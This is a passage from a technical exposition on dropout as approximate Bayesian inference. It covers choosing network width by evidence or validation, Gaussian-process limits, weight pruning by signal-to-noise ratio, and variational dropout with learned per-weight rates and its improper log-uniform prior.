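| 1 | −3.02 | −86 | −16.6 | −10.91 |
| 10 | −3.02 | −753 | −61.8 | −4.62 |
| 50 | −3.02 | −3,743 | −289 | −3.61 |
| 100 | −3.02 | −7,483 | −575 | −3.47 |

Under the dropout objective, the best width is 1 if the constants are included, but wider is always better if they are omitted, because many small contributions vary less from mask to mask than one large one. The evidence supports neither preference.

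The ELBO columns include another constant that grows with K, the entropy of the mask. Gal and colleagues restored this term to the loss to learn the drop rate. It is 0.69 nats per unit, which is small compared with the penalty on the weights.

The problem comes mainly from fixing s. If q were a factorised Gaussian with learned standard deviations, its ELBO would be exact at width 1 and −6.58 at width 100. An extra weight that the data barely constrain could keep nearly the same spread as under the prior, so it would barely lower the ELBO. The dropout objective penalises the same weight because the fixed s specifies its value to many decimal places. With learned standard deviations, the ELBO is still highest at width 1, by 3.6 nats, because the gap between q and the posterior grows with K. A bound that keeps every term can therefore still be misleading when used to compare widths.

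The quasi-KL objective of Hron and colleagues does not contain s, but the log evidence is not an upper bound on it, so it does not provide a score for comparing widths either.

### Surplus units and the KL approximation

The formula for the KL term is an approximation. Gal (2016) states in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that the match between the KL term and weight decay holds "for a large enough number of hidden units". Comparing widths would require including narrow networks, where the approximation is least justified.

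A small s largely removes this weakness, except for unneeded units. If training shrinks such a unit's outgoing weights to zero, the formula understates the KL divergence by 0.69 nats at p = 0.5.

Fifty unneeded units would give a wide network an undeserved bonus of about 35 nats. This is small compared with 37,700, but a 35-nat difference in log evidence would normally be overwhelming, because it means odds of about 10¹⁵ to one.

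### More units, the same model

In the derivation from a Gaussian process, K is only the number of random draws used to estimate the covariance function C.

Suppose the inputs are scaled so that w·x + b has a standard Gaussian distribution. With rectifier units, the exact prior variance of the function at x is 1/2. An estimate from K draws has a standard error of about 1.12/√K, which is 32% of the true value for 50 units, 22% for 100 and 2.2% for 10,000. On this reading, adding units only approximates the same model more closely. Choosing K is like choosing the number of samples in a simulation, where more samples give a better estimate and computing time sets the limit.

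K also limits the rank of the approximate covariance. For 500 training inputs, the exact covariance matrix is 500 by 500 and can have rank 500. With K = 50 hidden units, the approximate matrix has rank at most 50, because once the incoming weights are fixed, 50 outgoing weights determine the function's values at all 500 inputs. The lower rank reduces computation, since exact inference in a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples.

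The statistician Radford Neal had already studied the limit of infinitely many units in the 1990s. At any input, the output of a network with one hidden layer of K units is a sum of K independent random terms. If the variance of each outgoing weight is proportional to 1/K, the variance of the sum stays fixed as K grows, and the sum converges to a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process.

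*Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states the conditions as independent outgoing weights with a common variance c/K and a bounded non-linear function. A rectifier is not bounded, but its output has finite variance when the weights are Gaussian, which is enough for the theorem. Gal and Ghahramani use Gaussian outgoing weights, so the function is exactly Gaussian at any K for given incoming weights, and only the error in the estimated covariance has to average out as K grows.

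*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and Hron, 2018) and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended the result to networks with several hidden layers. The 2017 paper used the limiting Gaussian process for exact Bayesian regression, so the model no longer has a K to choose. According to Arbel and colleagues, the posterior over functions also converges to a Gaussian process.

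With the scaled prior, log Pr(D | K) levels off at the log evidence of the Gaussian process as K grows. Networks of width 10,000 and 20,000 are almost the same model, so even the exact evidence would barely favor one over the other. A Bayesian also does not need to keep the network small to prevent overfitting. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) credits Neal with showing that an arbitrarily large network can avoid overfitting if the prior variance of the weights scales with the size of the previous layer. The first hidden layer needs no such adjustment, because the number of inputs does not change.

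Without the scaling, the prior changes with the width. If every weight has prior variance 1, the standard deviation of the output grows as √K. Gal's thesis plots functions drawn from such priors. At a length-scale of 1, the vertical axis runs to about 30 for a network with 32 rectifier units and about 300 for one with 4,096. That ratio of about 10 is close to the predicted √128, or about 11. When Ghosh and colleagues fitted networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 units with unscaled priors to the same few noisy points, the predictive uncertainty became far too large as the width grew.

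Under an unscaled prior, the evidence does favor a particular width, but that width may be a poor guide to how many units the problem needs. If we remove the factor √(1/K) from the simple model above, the prior variance of f becomes K. The log evidence is then −3.02 at width 1, rises to a maximum of −2.35 at width 4 and falls to −3.47 at width 100. The maximum is at width 4 because a prior variance of 4 best fits an observed average of 2. One unit with a prior variance of 4 would give the same log evidence.

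The hidden units of a finite network can adapt to the data, whereas the covariance of the limiting Gaussian process is fixed in advance, so a finite network can be more than a poor approximation to an infinite one. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) notes that letting only some of the layers become infinitely wide restores the ability to learn features. Gal and Ghahramani also warn that the infinite limit does not easily transfer the properties of Gaussian processes to finite networks. Once they give the incoming weights their own posterior, networks of different widths are different models, and the evidence could in principle be highest at a moderate width, but the dropout objective lacks the terms needed to find that width.

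### What the derivation says about architecture

The Bayesian derivation gives some practical guidance on architecture. Most concretely, the decay on the outgoing weights, K p/(2τN), must grow with the width K to keep the prior over functions the same. With N = 500 examples, p = 0.5 and τ = 1, the decay is 0.025 for 50 units and 0.05 for 100. Doubling the width without changing the decay doubles the prior variance of the output.

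The rule computes the decay from a given width K. If we instead find the best decay on held-out data and solve for K, the answer depends on the prior variance of each output, which is set by convention. If we double that variance, the same decay implies twice the width. Gal and Ghahramani observe that K acts here much like the prior length-scale, as another setting that controls how strongly the prior shrinks the weights.

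They also suggest choosing the non-linear function and the regularization from beliefs about the function to be learned. If it should be smooth, with uncertainty that increases far from the data, cosine units with ordinary weight decay might be appropriate. This is a reasonable use of the theory, because the non-linear function and the prior on the incoming weights determine the covariance C. But C does not depend on the width K, so two people who agree about how smooth the function is could choose 50 units and 5,000 without contradicting each other.

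*Deep Insights* recommends using a large model but gives no upper limit on its size. Gal reasons that a model with more parameters can explain the data in more ways and so gives larger uncertainty far from the data. In experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath, however, wider layers reduced the measured uncertainty, which casts doubt on Gal's reasoning.

### Comparing widths on held-out data

A designer can compare widths by training a network at each width and scoring its predictions on held-out data. For dropout, the natural score is the log predictive density averaged over random masks. This score depends only on the predictions, so it does not include the KL term or its constants. Each width should preferably have its own search for the drop rate, weight decay and noise precision.

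This is validation, and it works equally well for networks with no Bayesian interpretation. It also evaluates the whole procedure, including the mask noise. The spread of dropout's predictions depends on the width, so a width may score well because its noise happens to suit the data, even if the underlying function is no better.

Gal and Ghahramani used validation to set the noise precision in their regression experiments, but not to choose the width. They used 50 units, as an earlier paper had, so that the results would be comparable, and then chose low drop rates partly because the network was small. For the simulated agent, they kept the original network, whose designers had made it small to avoid overfitting, and said that in a real application they would use a larger one with dropout.

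Validation and the evidence can disagree, because they measure different things. The evidence is a product of predictions, each made from the data seen so far:

Pr(D | K) = Pr(y₁ | K) × Pr(y₂ | y₁, K) × Pr(y₃ | y₁, y₂, K) × …

The evidence includes the early predictions, which a model makes from little more than its prior, whereas validation scores only the predictions made after training. In the coin example with five heads in ten tosses, the evidence was 2.7 times higher for the fair coin than for the flexible model. But after those ten tosses, both models give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, so they would score the same on a held-out toss.

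For someone who only wants good predictions, the validation score is usually more relevant than the evidence, and it is less sensitive to a badly chosen prior. *Deep Insights* reports that when MacKay compared neural networks by their approximate evidence in 1992, networks with higher evidence generally had lower test error. This did not hold for some networks under an unsuitable prior until MacKay changed the prior.

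## Why ordinary dropout ranks no weight and leaves the trained network at full width

A designer could train one wide network and then prune it, deleting the parts that matter least, instead of training a network at each of several widths. Pruning requires a ranking of the weights or units. A Bayesian posterior can rank weights by how clearly each differs from zero, but ordinary dropout's approximating distribution gives every weight in a layer the same relative uncertainty, so it cannot provide this ranking.

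### One ratio for every weight

A natural score for a weight is its signal-to-noise ratio, the absolute value of its mean divided by its standard deviation. Under dropout, a weight with learned value m has mean pm and standard deviation |m| × √(p(1 − p)), so

ratio = √(p/(1 − p))

At a given drop probability p, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is the same for every weight, because the learned value cancels. The ratio is 1 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 0.8 and 3 at p = 0.9. For example, at p = 0.5 a weight of 2 has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and a weight of 0.002 has a mean and standard deviation of 0.001.

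Other versions of dropout have the same property. DropConnect deletes weights independently, but each weight still has the same two possible values. Gaussian dropout has a ratio of 1/√alpha, and Srivastava and colleagues set alpha to (1 − p)/p, which gives √(p/(1 − p)) again. If layers have different keep probabilities, their ratios differ only because the designer chose different settings. With p = 0.8 for inputs and 0.5 for hidden units, pruning by this ratio would remove every weight that leaves a hidden unit before any weight that leaves an input. Only a separate keep probability for each weight or unit could break the ties within a layer.

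An exact posterior distinguishes between weights. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with variance 1, the prior is flat and there are 100 observations. The first input is always 1 or −1, the second is always 0.1 or −0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the least-squares estimate is 0.5 for both weights, their posterior standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is therefore 5 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, so the second could easily be zero. Dropout training without weight decay also learns 0.5 for both weights, but at p = 0.5 it gives both a ratio of 1.

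A designer can still rank the learned weights by size, as in any trained network, but size depends partly on how the layers are scaled. If we multiply a rectifier unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same output under every mask, but the ranking may reverse. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) notes that scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor does not affect dropout. Weight decay does favor a particular scale, but that preference comes from the prior, not the masks.

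### Pruning with a learned mean and variance

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own Gaussian with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. At each training step, the method draws ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight, sets the weight to μ + σε, runs the network and adjusts μ and σ to raise the ELBO. Training reduces σ for weights where small changes harm the fit, while the KL term keeps σ large for weights where they make little difference.

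Blundell and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on MNIST. They then sorted the weights by |μ|/σ and set those with the lowest ratios to zero.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

Removing 98% of the weights added only 15 mistakes on 10,000 test digits. The ratios formed two groups, with the boundary near the 75% cut-off. Blundell and colleagues took the rise in error from 1.24% to 1.29% beyond this boundary as a sign that the ratio is related to performance, but five extra mistakes are weak evidence. They also did not compare the ratio with ranking by |μ| alone, so the experiment shows that pruning by the ratio works, but not that it works better than pruning by |μ|.

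A separate variance for each weight was not enough for good predictions. With a simple Gaussian prior, Bayes by Backprop had an error of 2.04% at this width, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training and 1.36% for dropout. Its error fell to 1.32% with a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian and a narrow one. (The pruned network started at 1.24% because it came from the end of training, while the other figures are for networks chosen by validation error.)

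This method doesn't choose a width by itself either, because the designer picks the cut-off and the table counts weights, not units. But it does give the designer a ranking from the approximate posterior. Blundell and colleagues also found that dropout left fewer weights near zero than ordinary training did, so dropout does not seem to drive unneeded weights to zero, which would make pruning by size easier.

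### Masks that the data do not update

The ratio is constant because the mask distribution is fixed. *Bayesian Dropout* (Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt, 2015) makes this the defining feature of the method, stating that the dropout distribution "is not inferred from data".

They first considered treating the masks as unknowns, as Maeda had, and applying Bayes' rule. To recover dropout instead, Herlau and colleagues required the distribution of the masks to stay the same after seeing the data. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, the one closest to the prior in KL divergence gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to

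prior × exp(average over masks of the log likelihood)

With unknown masks, the second factor would be the average of the likelihood itself. Suppose we compare two settings of the weights using one observation and two equally likely masks.

| Setting | Likelihood, mask 1 | Likelihood, mask 2 | Average likelihood | Dropout's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

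If the mask is unknown, setting A is better, and the posterior probability of mask 1 there is 0.999, so we would know which units to keep. Dropout favors setting B, where both masks fit equally well. In general, its objective rewards weights that work under every mask, and with such weights the data contain little information about which mask is best.

### Full width at prediction time

Dropout never removes a unit permanently. Prediction with rescaled weights uses all the units, and MC dropout uses a different random part of the network in each pass, so both methods require storing every weight.

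Srivastava and colleagues trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 8,192 units each and more than 65 million parameters on 60,000 images. Dropout deleted half the hidden units for each training example. Each example therefore used only about a quarter of the weights between the two hidden layers, because a weight is used only if both units it connects are kept. Prediction used all the weights, and the network's error was 0.95%, compared with 1.01% for a network half as wide.

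A layer usually needs to be wider with dropout than without it. If each unit is kept with probability p, a layer of n units has only pn units present on average during training. The 2014 paper's rule of thumb is therefore to enlarge a layer from n units to at least n/p.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this rule on MNIST. With three hidden layers of 2,048 units, a keep probability p of 0.1 gave an error of 2.7%. They then varied the widths so that pn stayed at 256 in the first two layers and 512 in the last. At p = 0.1, the layers had 2,560, 2,560 and 5,120 units, and the error was 1.7%. The best keep probability in this experiment was about 0.6, giving widths of roughly 430 and 850. The rule is useful for adjusting a known width, but the designer has to find n by some other method, and n/p is only a minimum.

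Dropout makes hidden units less active but does not remove them. In an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with 256 rectifier units, dropout reduced the mean activation from about 2.0 to 0.7, and many more activations were near zero. But a unit that is inactive for one digit may be active for another, so it may still be necessary. Srivastava and colleagues also found that restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network with one hidden layer, had fewer dead units with dropout than with standard training.

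### Equal contributions from the hidden units

In a simple case, one can prove that dropout spreads the work evenly. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied networks with one hidden layer and no non-linear function. Let c_i be the length of unit i's incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the program divides by p during training, the squared error averaged over masks is

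ordinary error + ((1 − p)/p) × Σ_i c_i²

For a given total, a sum of squares is smallest when its terms are equal. Two units that each contribute 1 give a sum of squares of 2, while contributions of 2 and 0 give 4. In a network without a non-linear function, contributions can always be redistributed among the hidden units without changing the output. Mianjy and colleagues proved that all units have the same contribution c_i at every global optimum. They also trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, and the variance of the c_i fell to zero, faster at higher drop rates.

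The same paper shows that dropout can simplify the function a network computes. Suppose the correct function multiplies one input direction by 2 and another by 0.5, and the network has two hidden units with p = 0.5. At the optimum, the network multiplies the directions by 1.33 and 0. A single hidden unit could compute this function, but with dropout the network uses both, and each computes half of the same output. With ten hidden units, the factors are 1.79 and 0.29, so the network keeps the second direction. Dropout can therefore produce a simpler function without using fewer units, and the simplification weakens as the layer widens.

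In *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017), Cavazza, Lane and colleagues asked whether dropout could also choose the number of units. Matrix factorization approximates a large matrix by the product of two thinner ones, and each pair of columns in the thin matrices plays the role of a hidden unit. If we duplicate every column and divide all entries by √2, the product stays the same. There are now twice as many contributions, each half as large, so the sum of their squares, which dropout penalizes, is halved. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as we like. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (2017) likewise concludes that a fixed rate promotes "oversized factorizations". The dropout objective without its constants favors width in the same way.

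Cavazza and colleagues raised the drop rate with the number of columns, d, so that duplicating columns no longer lowers the penalty. If the keep probability is 0.5 for one column, their formula makes it 1/(d + 1) for d columns, or about 0.09 for ten. In their simulations, this version correctly recovered low-rank matrices from noisy data, but a fixed rate did not. The limit on size comes from this formula, which the designer has to add to ordinary dropout.

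Rectifier networks can behave differently. In *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*, Welper (2026) trained networks with 16 to 256 rectifier units on 100 samples of the function x², with a second input, y, that had no effect. Welper measured each unit's contribution by the size of its output times its outgoing weight. With drop rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the contributions formed two plateaus, one for units that responded only to x and one for units that also responded to y. The plateaus did not appear without dropout. Welper attributes them to training either giving a unit a useful direction or switching it off by setting its outgoing weight to zero.

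This is an exception to the idea that dropout keeps every unit in use, and Welper suggests that future pruning methods could use it. But the information is in the learned weights, not in dropout's uncertainty, because the signal-to-noise ratio is the same on both plateaus. The evidence also covers only one simple function, and the networks had lower overall error without dropout.

### Random sub-networks

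If many units make similar contributions, a network should still work after losing a random selection of them. In *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, Mianjy and Arora (2020) proved such a result for very wide networks with one hidden layer of rectifiers, on data that these networks can separate by a margin. With high probability, the average test error of the thinned networks sampled during training falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. Mianjy and Arora describe this as compression, because each thinned network has only about pK of the K hidden units, where p is the probability of keeping a unit.

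They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST with dropout on the top hidden layer and a keep probability of 0.2. For layers of 100 to 100,000 units, they drew 100 random masks and tested the resulting sub-networks, each with about a fifth of the layer's units. As the width increased, the sub-networks' accuracy came closer to the full network's. In a related test on the masks used during training, the gap was larger for narrow layers and high drop rates.

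Width probably helps for the same reason that dropout's spread shrank with width in Verdoja and Kyrki's model. For a sum of equal contributions at p = 0.2, the relative standard deviation over masks is 20% with 100 units and 0.6% with 100,000, so nearly all masks give almost the same output in a wide layer.

A network's tolerance of random deletions does not show which units to delete or how many it needs. The keep probability fixes the approximate size of the sub-networks in advance. If it is one fifth and the network has 100,000 units, each sub-network has about 20,000, though a few hundred well-chosen units might do just as well. One could rank the units by deleting each one alone and measuring the error on held-out data, which works with or without dropout. For 1,000 units this takes 1,000 tests, and the ranking can still mislead. If two units do nearly the same job, deleting either one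 may do little harm even though deleting both does a lot.

### Dropout as a prior on relevance

Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, make the best case that dropout contains a way to select units. They connect it with automatic relevance determination (ARD), a Bayesian method in which a unit's outgoing weights share a scale that has its own prior. If the posterior puts that scale close to zero, all the unit's outgoing weights are close to zero, and the unit can be deleted.

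Suppose every weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ₀, and each unit has a random scale ξ. Multiplying a unit's output by ξ has the same effect on the next layer as multiplying all its outgoing weights by ξ. For a given ξ, the scaled weights have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ₀ξ, which is an ARD prior. The distribution of the noise ξ is therefore a prior on the scales. This equivalence is exact for any non-linear function.

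In dropout, ξ is either one or zero, which gives a spike-and-slab prior (a point mass at zero mixed with a Gaussian), like the one Gal considered in *Deep Insights*. Statisticians use such priors to select variables. Gal and Ghahramani put a similar mixture in the approximating distribution q rather than in the prior. With DropConnect, every weight has its own scale, so the prior does not group the weights by unit. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that this may be why fewer people use DropConnect than dropout.

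The result about the prior is correct, but it does not rank the units, because at p = 0.5 the prior gives each one the same 50% chance of being relevant. Differences between units can come only from the posterior over the scales, which dropout training does not compute. Nalisnick and colleagues show that dropout with weight decay maximises a lower bound on the log posterior density of the weights, with the scales averaged out. Training therefore produces a single estimate of the weights and no estimate of any unit's scale.

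They point out that Kuo and Mallick had combined switches and weights in the same way for linear regression in 1998. But Kuo and Mallick wanted the posterior probability that each input belongs in the model, which is useful for ranking the inputs. Suppose there are 20 observations with noise of variance 1, two uncorrelated inputs that are always 1 or −1, and a prior with p = 0.5 and σ₀ = 1. If the least-squares weights are 1 and 0.1, the posterior probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.19. Dropout keeps each input with probability 0.5, however many observations there are.

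Nalisnick and colleagues see the fixed rate as an advantage. If the noise is part of the prior, it should not change with the data, so Osband's objection that dropout's spread does not shrink with more data no longer applies. This argument is consistent, but it also means the noise does not reflect evidence from the data about a unit's relevance.

They also tried giving more influence to masks that fit the data better. For each update, they weighted the gradients from several masks by the corresponding likelihoods. This gave a higher test log likelihood than Gal and Ghahramani's published dropout results on six of seven regression data sets. But in one test with ten masks and a drop rate of 0.005, most of the masks had a weight close to 1/10, which means they fit the data about equally well. At that rate, 78% of the masks for a layer of 50 units delete nothing. The weights varied more at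 a drop rate of 0.5, but training then failed to converge without many more hidden units. Even when the weights vary, they apply to whole masks during a single update and do not accumulate into a score for each unit.

To infer the scales, Nalisnick and colleagues had to replace dropout training with another variational method, which learns a Gaussian for each weight and repeatedly updates the scales from the current means and variances. They also added a scale for each layer, so that inference could in principle remove whole layers from networks with connections that skip over them. On the Boston housing data, the combined prior shrank most rows of the weight matrix between the hidden layers and left one row large. The dropout network's weights also showed some structure by row, but Nalisnick and colleagues caution that the two are not strictly comparable. The regression experiments used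 an inverse-gamma prior, which keeps the estimated scales above zero, so even this method would need a cut-off before it could delete a unit.

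## Learning a separate dropout rate for each weight or unit

Like ordinary dropout, Concrete Dropout has only one keep probability per layer, so it cannot rank the weights within a layer. If training adjusted a separate dropout rate for each weight or unit, as Maeda did for the inputs of a linear classifier, the designer could rank them by rate and delete those that are almost always dropped. The best-known method of this kind for individual weights developed from Gaussian dropout, whose noise changes smoothly with its rate.

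### The prior behind Gaussian dropout

Gaussian dropout multiplies units or weights by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance alpha. If alpha = (1 − p)/p, the noise has the same mean and variance as an ordinary mask divided by p. When each weight has its own noise, a weight with learned value m has the approximating distribution

q(w) = Gaussian(m, alpha × m²)

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, looked for a prior under which training with this noise is variational inference. Gaussian dropout on its own maximises the average log likelihood under the noise, with no weight decay, so it can match an ELBO only if the KL divergence from q to the prior does not depend on m.

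We can write the weight as w = mε, where ε is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance alpha. Multiplying a random number by m adds log|m| to its entropy, so

KL(q ‖ prior) = −entropy(ε) − log|m| − average of log prior(mε)

The last term has to cancel −log|m|. A prior density of C/|w| does this, because its logarithm at mε is log C − log|m| − log|ε|. What remains is

KL(q ‖ prior) = −entropy(ε) + average of log|ε| − log C

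which does not contain m. Kingma and colleagues conclude that no other prior has this property, because any further term in the log prior would leave something that depends on m.

This prior is called log-uniform because it is flat in log|w|. It gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 the same mass as the range from 1 to 10. There are infinitely many such tenfold ranges, so the total mass is infinite for any positive C, which makes the prior improper.

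### How alpha becomes learnable

The KL divergence does depend on alpha. The table shows its value for one weight, with the arbitrary constant log C chosen so that the divergence is zero when alpha is infinite.

| Keep probability | Alpha | Mean / standard deviation | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 0.047 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

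More noise lowers this penalty but usually worsens the fit, so training can balance the penalty against the fit by adjusting alpha along with the weights. At small alpha, making the noise ten times smaller adds 2.3 nats to the penalty. Kingma and colleagues interpret this as penalizing each significant digit of the weight.

Drawing separate weights for every training example would be slow, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million random numbers per example. But the sum entering each unit is Gaussian, with mean Σ a_i m_i and variance Σ alpha_i a_i² m_i², where a_i is the output of unit i in the previous layer. One can therefore draw the 1,000 sums directly, much as DropConnect does at prediction time. In Kingma and colleagues' MNIST experiment, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 1,635 seconds to 7.4 seconds.

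"Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick" proposed learning an alpha for each layer, unit or weight, but limited alpha to at most 1, which corresponds to a keep probability of at least 0.5. Larger values made the gradients so noisy that training got stuck in poor local optima, and the paper's formula for the KL divergence was accurate only up to alpha = 1. Under this limit, each weight's mean is at least as large in magnitude as its standard deviation, so no weight can become almost pure noise during training.

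On MNIST and CIFAR-10, learned dropout rates did as well as fixed ones or better at every network size tested. The gain was largest in small networks, where fixed dropout often caused underfitting and the learned rates were much lower than in large networks. Dividing the KL term by three improved the results further, although the objective is then no longer an ELBO.

### A separate alpha for every weight

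Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap on alpha and gave each weight its own value. They introduced a formula for the KL divergence that is accurate to within 0.009 nats for all values of alpha, and they reduced the noise in the gradients. If w = m(1 + √alpha × ε), with ε now a standard Gaussian, the derivative of w with respect to m is 1 + √alpha × ε, which has a standard deviation of 10 when alpha is 100. They instead wrote w = m + σε and trained m and σ separately, so the derivative is 1 and alpha is σ²/m².

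A weight's ratio of mean to standard deviation is 1/√alpha, so ranking weights by alpha is equivalent to ranking them by the ratio that Blundell and colleagues used. In the earlier regression with two uncorrelated inputs and 100 observations, both weights had a least-squares estimate of 0.5, with standard errors of 0.1 and 1. With separate alphas, the best q for the first weight is close to the exact posterior, with m = 0.48, a standard deviation of 0.10 and an alpha of 0.046. For the second weight, the objective keeps improving as alpha goes to infinity.

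As alpha goes to infinity, m shrinks fast enough that the noise in the weight goes to zero. In a regression with one input, the best m for a given alpha is the least-squares estimate divided by 1 + alpha. If the estimate is 2, raising alpha from 20 to 1,000 reduces m from 0.095 to 0.002 and the standard deviation of the weight from 0.43 to 0.06. In the limit, q is a point mass at zero, so deleting the weight doesn't change the network's output.

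Training stops before alpha reaches infinity, so the designer still has to choose a cut-off. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes removing weights as a step after training. Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero if log alpha was above 3, which corresponds to an alpha above about 20 and a keep probability below 0.05. This usually did not hurt accuracy, so the network needed no retraining.

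They tested the method on MNIST with LeNet-300-100, which has two fully connected hidden layers, and LeNet-5, which is convolutional. The table compares it with three other ways to remove weights.

| Method | LeNet-300-100: error | Fewer weights | LeNet-5: error | Fewer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 1.64% | – | 0.80% | – |
| Earlier pruning method | 1.59% | 12× | 0.77% | 12× |
| Dynamic Network Surgery | 1.99% | 56× | 0.91% | 111× |
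| Soft Weight Sharing | 1.94% | 23× | 0.97% | 200× |
| Separate alphas | 1.92% | 68× | 0.75% | 280× |

On CIFAR-10, a larger VGG-type network had an error of 7.3% both before and after the method removed 47 of every 48 weights. On CIFAR-100, the method removed up to 40 of every 41 weights, with a moderate loss of accuracy.

When the larger networks were trained from random initial weights, the KL term eliminated many weights before training could make them useful. Molchanov and colleagues therefore started from a network trained in the ordinary way. One can also leave out the KL term at first and phase it in.

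Another test used training images with random labels. A network with ordinary dropout can memorise them. With a separate alpha for each weight, training removed every weight, and the network gave the same prediction for all images. When training started from a network that had already memorised the labels, the network still fitted them, but the objective was worse than for the network with no weights left.

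### The log-uniform prior has no posterior

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) showed in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* that these results cannot be explained as Bayesian inference about which weights the data support, though they resemble it. Their 2018 paper extends the argument. An improper prior can still give a valid posterior if its product with the likelihood has a finite integral, but with the log-uniform prior the integral is generally infinite.

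The problem occurs near zero. Suppose the data have likelihood L when a certain weight is zero. If L is positive and the likelihood is continuous, it stays above L/2 in some small interval around zero. Between two positive values δ₁ and δ₂ in that interval, the prior times the likelihood has an integral of at least

(C × L/2) × log(δ₂/δ₁)

Moving δ₁ ten times closer to zero adds at least 2.3 × C × L/2, and we can repeat this indefinitely. The evidence Pr(D) is therefore infinite, so Bayes' rule does not give a posterior. More data does not fix this, because L may become tiny but stays positive. Hron and colleagues note that the argument covers standard networks with rectifier or sigmoid units.

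The integral can also diverge in the tails. One example is logistic regression with a single weight, where the probability of the label 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and one observation of that label at x = 1. For every w above some positive k, the likelihood is greater than 1/(1 + e^(−k)). The integral of the prior times the likelihood from k upwards is therefore at least C/(1 + e^(−k)) times the integral of 1/w, which is infinite. Very large weights fit this observation almost perfectly, and the prior falls too slowly for the integral to converge.

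An obvious fix is to restrict the prior to |w| between a small lower limit and a large upper limit. The posterior then exists, but it depends on these limits. The table applies Hron and colleagues' formulas to the logistic example, still with one observation.

| Allowed range of \|w\| | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10 | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| 10⁻³ to 1,000 | 72 | 176 |
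| 10⁻⁶ to 1,000 | 48 | 148 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

As the range widens, the mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how fast each end moves. Kingma and colleagues connected the prior with floating-point numbers, which cover a wide but finite range. But if we extend this range equally at both ends, as a more precise number format would, the mean in the logistic example goes to infinity. The cutoffs are therefore a substantive prior assumption that needs justification.

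### Penalised maximum likelihood

Without a finite Pr(D), the training objective is not a lower bound on the log evidence. What training does is still well defined. Hron and colleagues describe it as penalised maximum likelihood, which fits m and σ to the data while charging a penalty for certain values. They found an exact formula for the slope of that penalty. With u = m²/(2σ²),

slope of KL with respect to u = D(√u)/√u

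where D is Dawson's integral, a function that standard software can compute. The slope is always positive, so the penalty is smallest when the mean is zero or the noise is infinite. This explains the sparsity without a posterior. Hron and colleagues compare the method with the lasso, a regression technique that penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets some of them to zero. The learned σ does not have its usual interpretation as uncertainty, and the method may overfit.

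In a regression with uncorrelated inputs, the best alpha for a weight is infinite whenever its least-squares estimate is less than one standard error from zero, and the cut-off at log alpha = 3 corresponds to 1.04 standard errors. The estimate for an input with no effect is farther from zero than that about 30% of the time by chance, so this cut-off keeps about 30% of useless inputs however many observations there are. Selecting inputs by the evidence under a fixed, proper prior is stricter, and becomes more so as data accumulate. With inputs of 1 or −1, noise of variance 1, a standard Gaussian prior on the weight and even prior odds, it favors including an input only if the estimate is more than 2.2 standard errors from zero at 100 observations, and more than 3.0 at 10,000.

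The arbitrary constant in the KL divergence also rules out using the objective to compare widths. Molchanov and colleagues chose the constant so that the divergence is zero for a completely noisy weight, and said that this makes the bound comparable between networks of different sizes. Kingma and colleagues had set the divergence to zero at alpha = 1. With that choice, each completely noisy weight raises the bound by 0.43 nats, so a million such weights would raise it by about 430,000 nats. The improper prior gives no reason to prefer either convention. The random-label experiment avoids this problem because it compares two settings of the same network, so the constants cancel.

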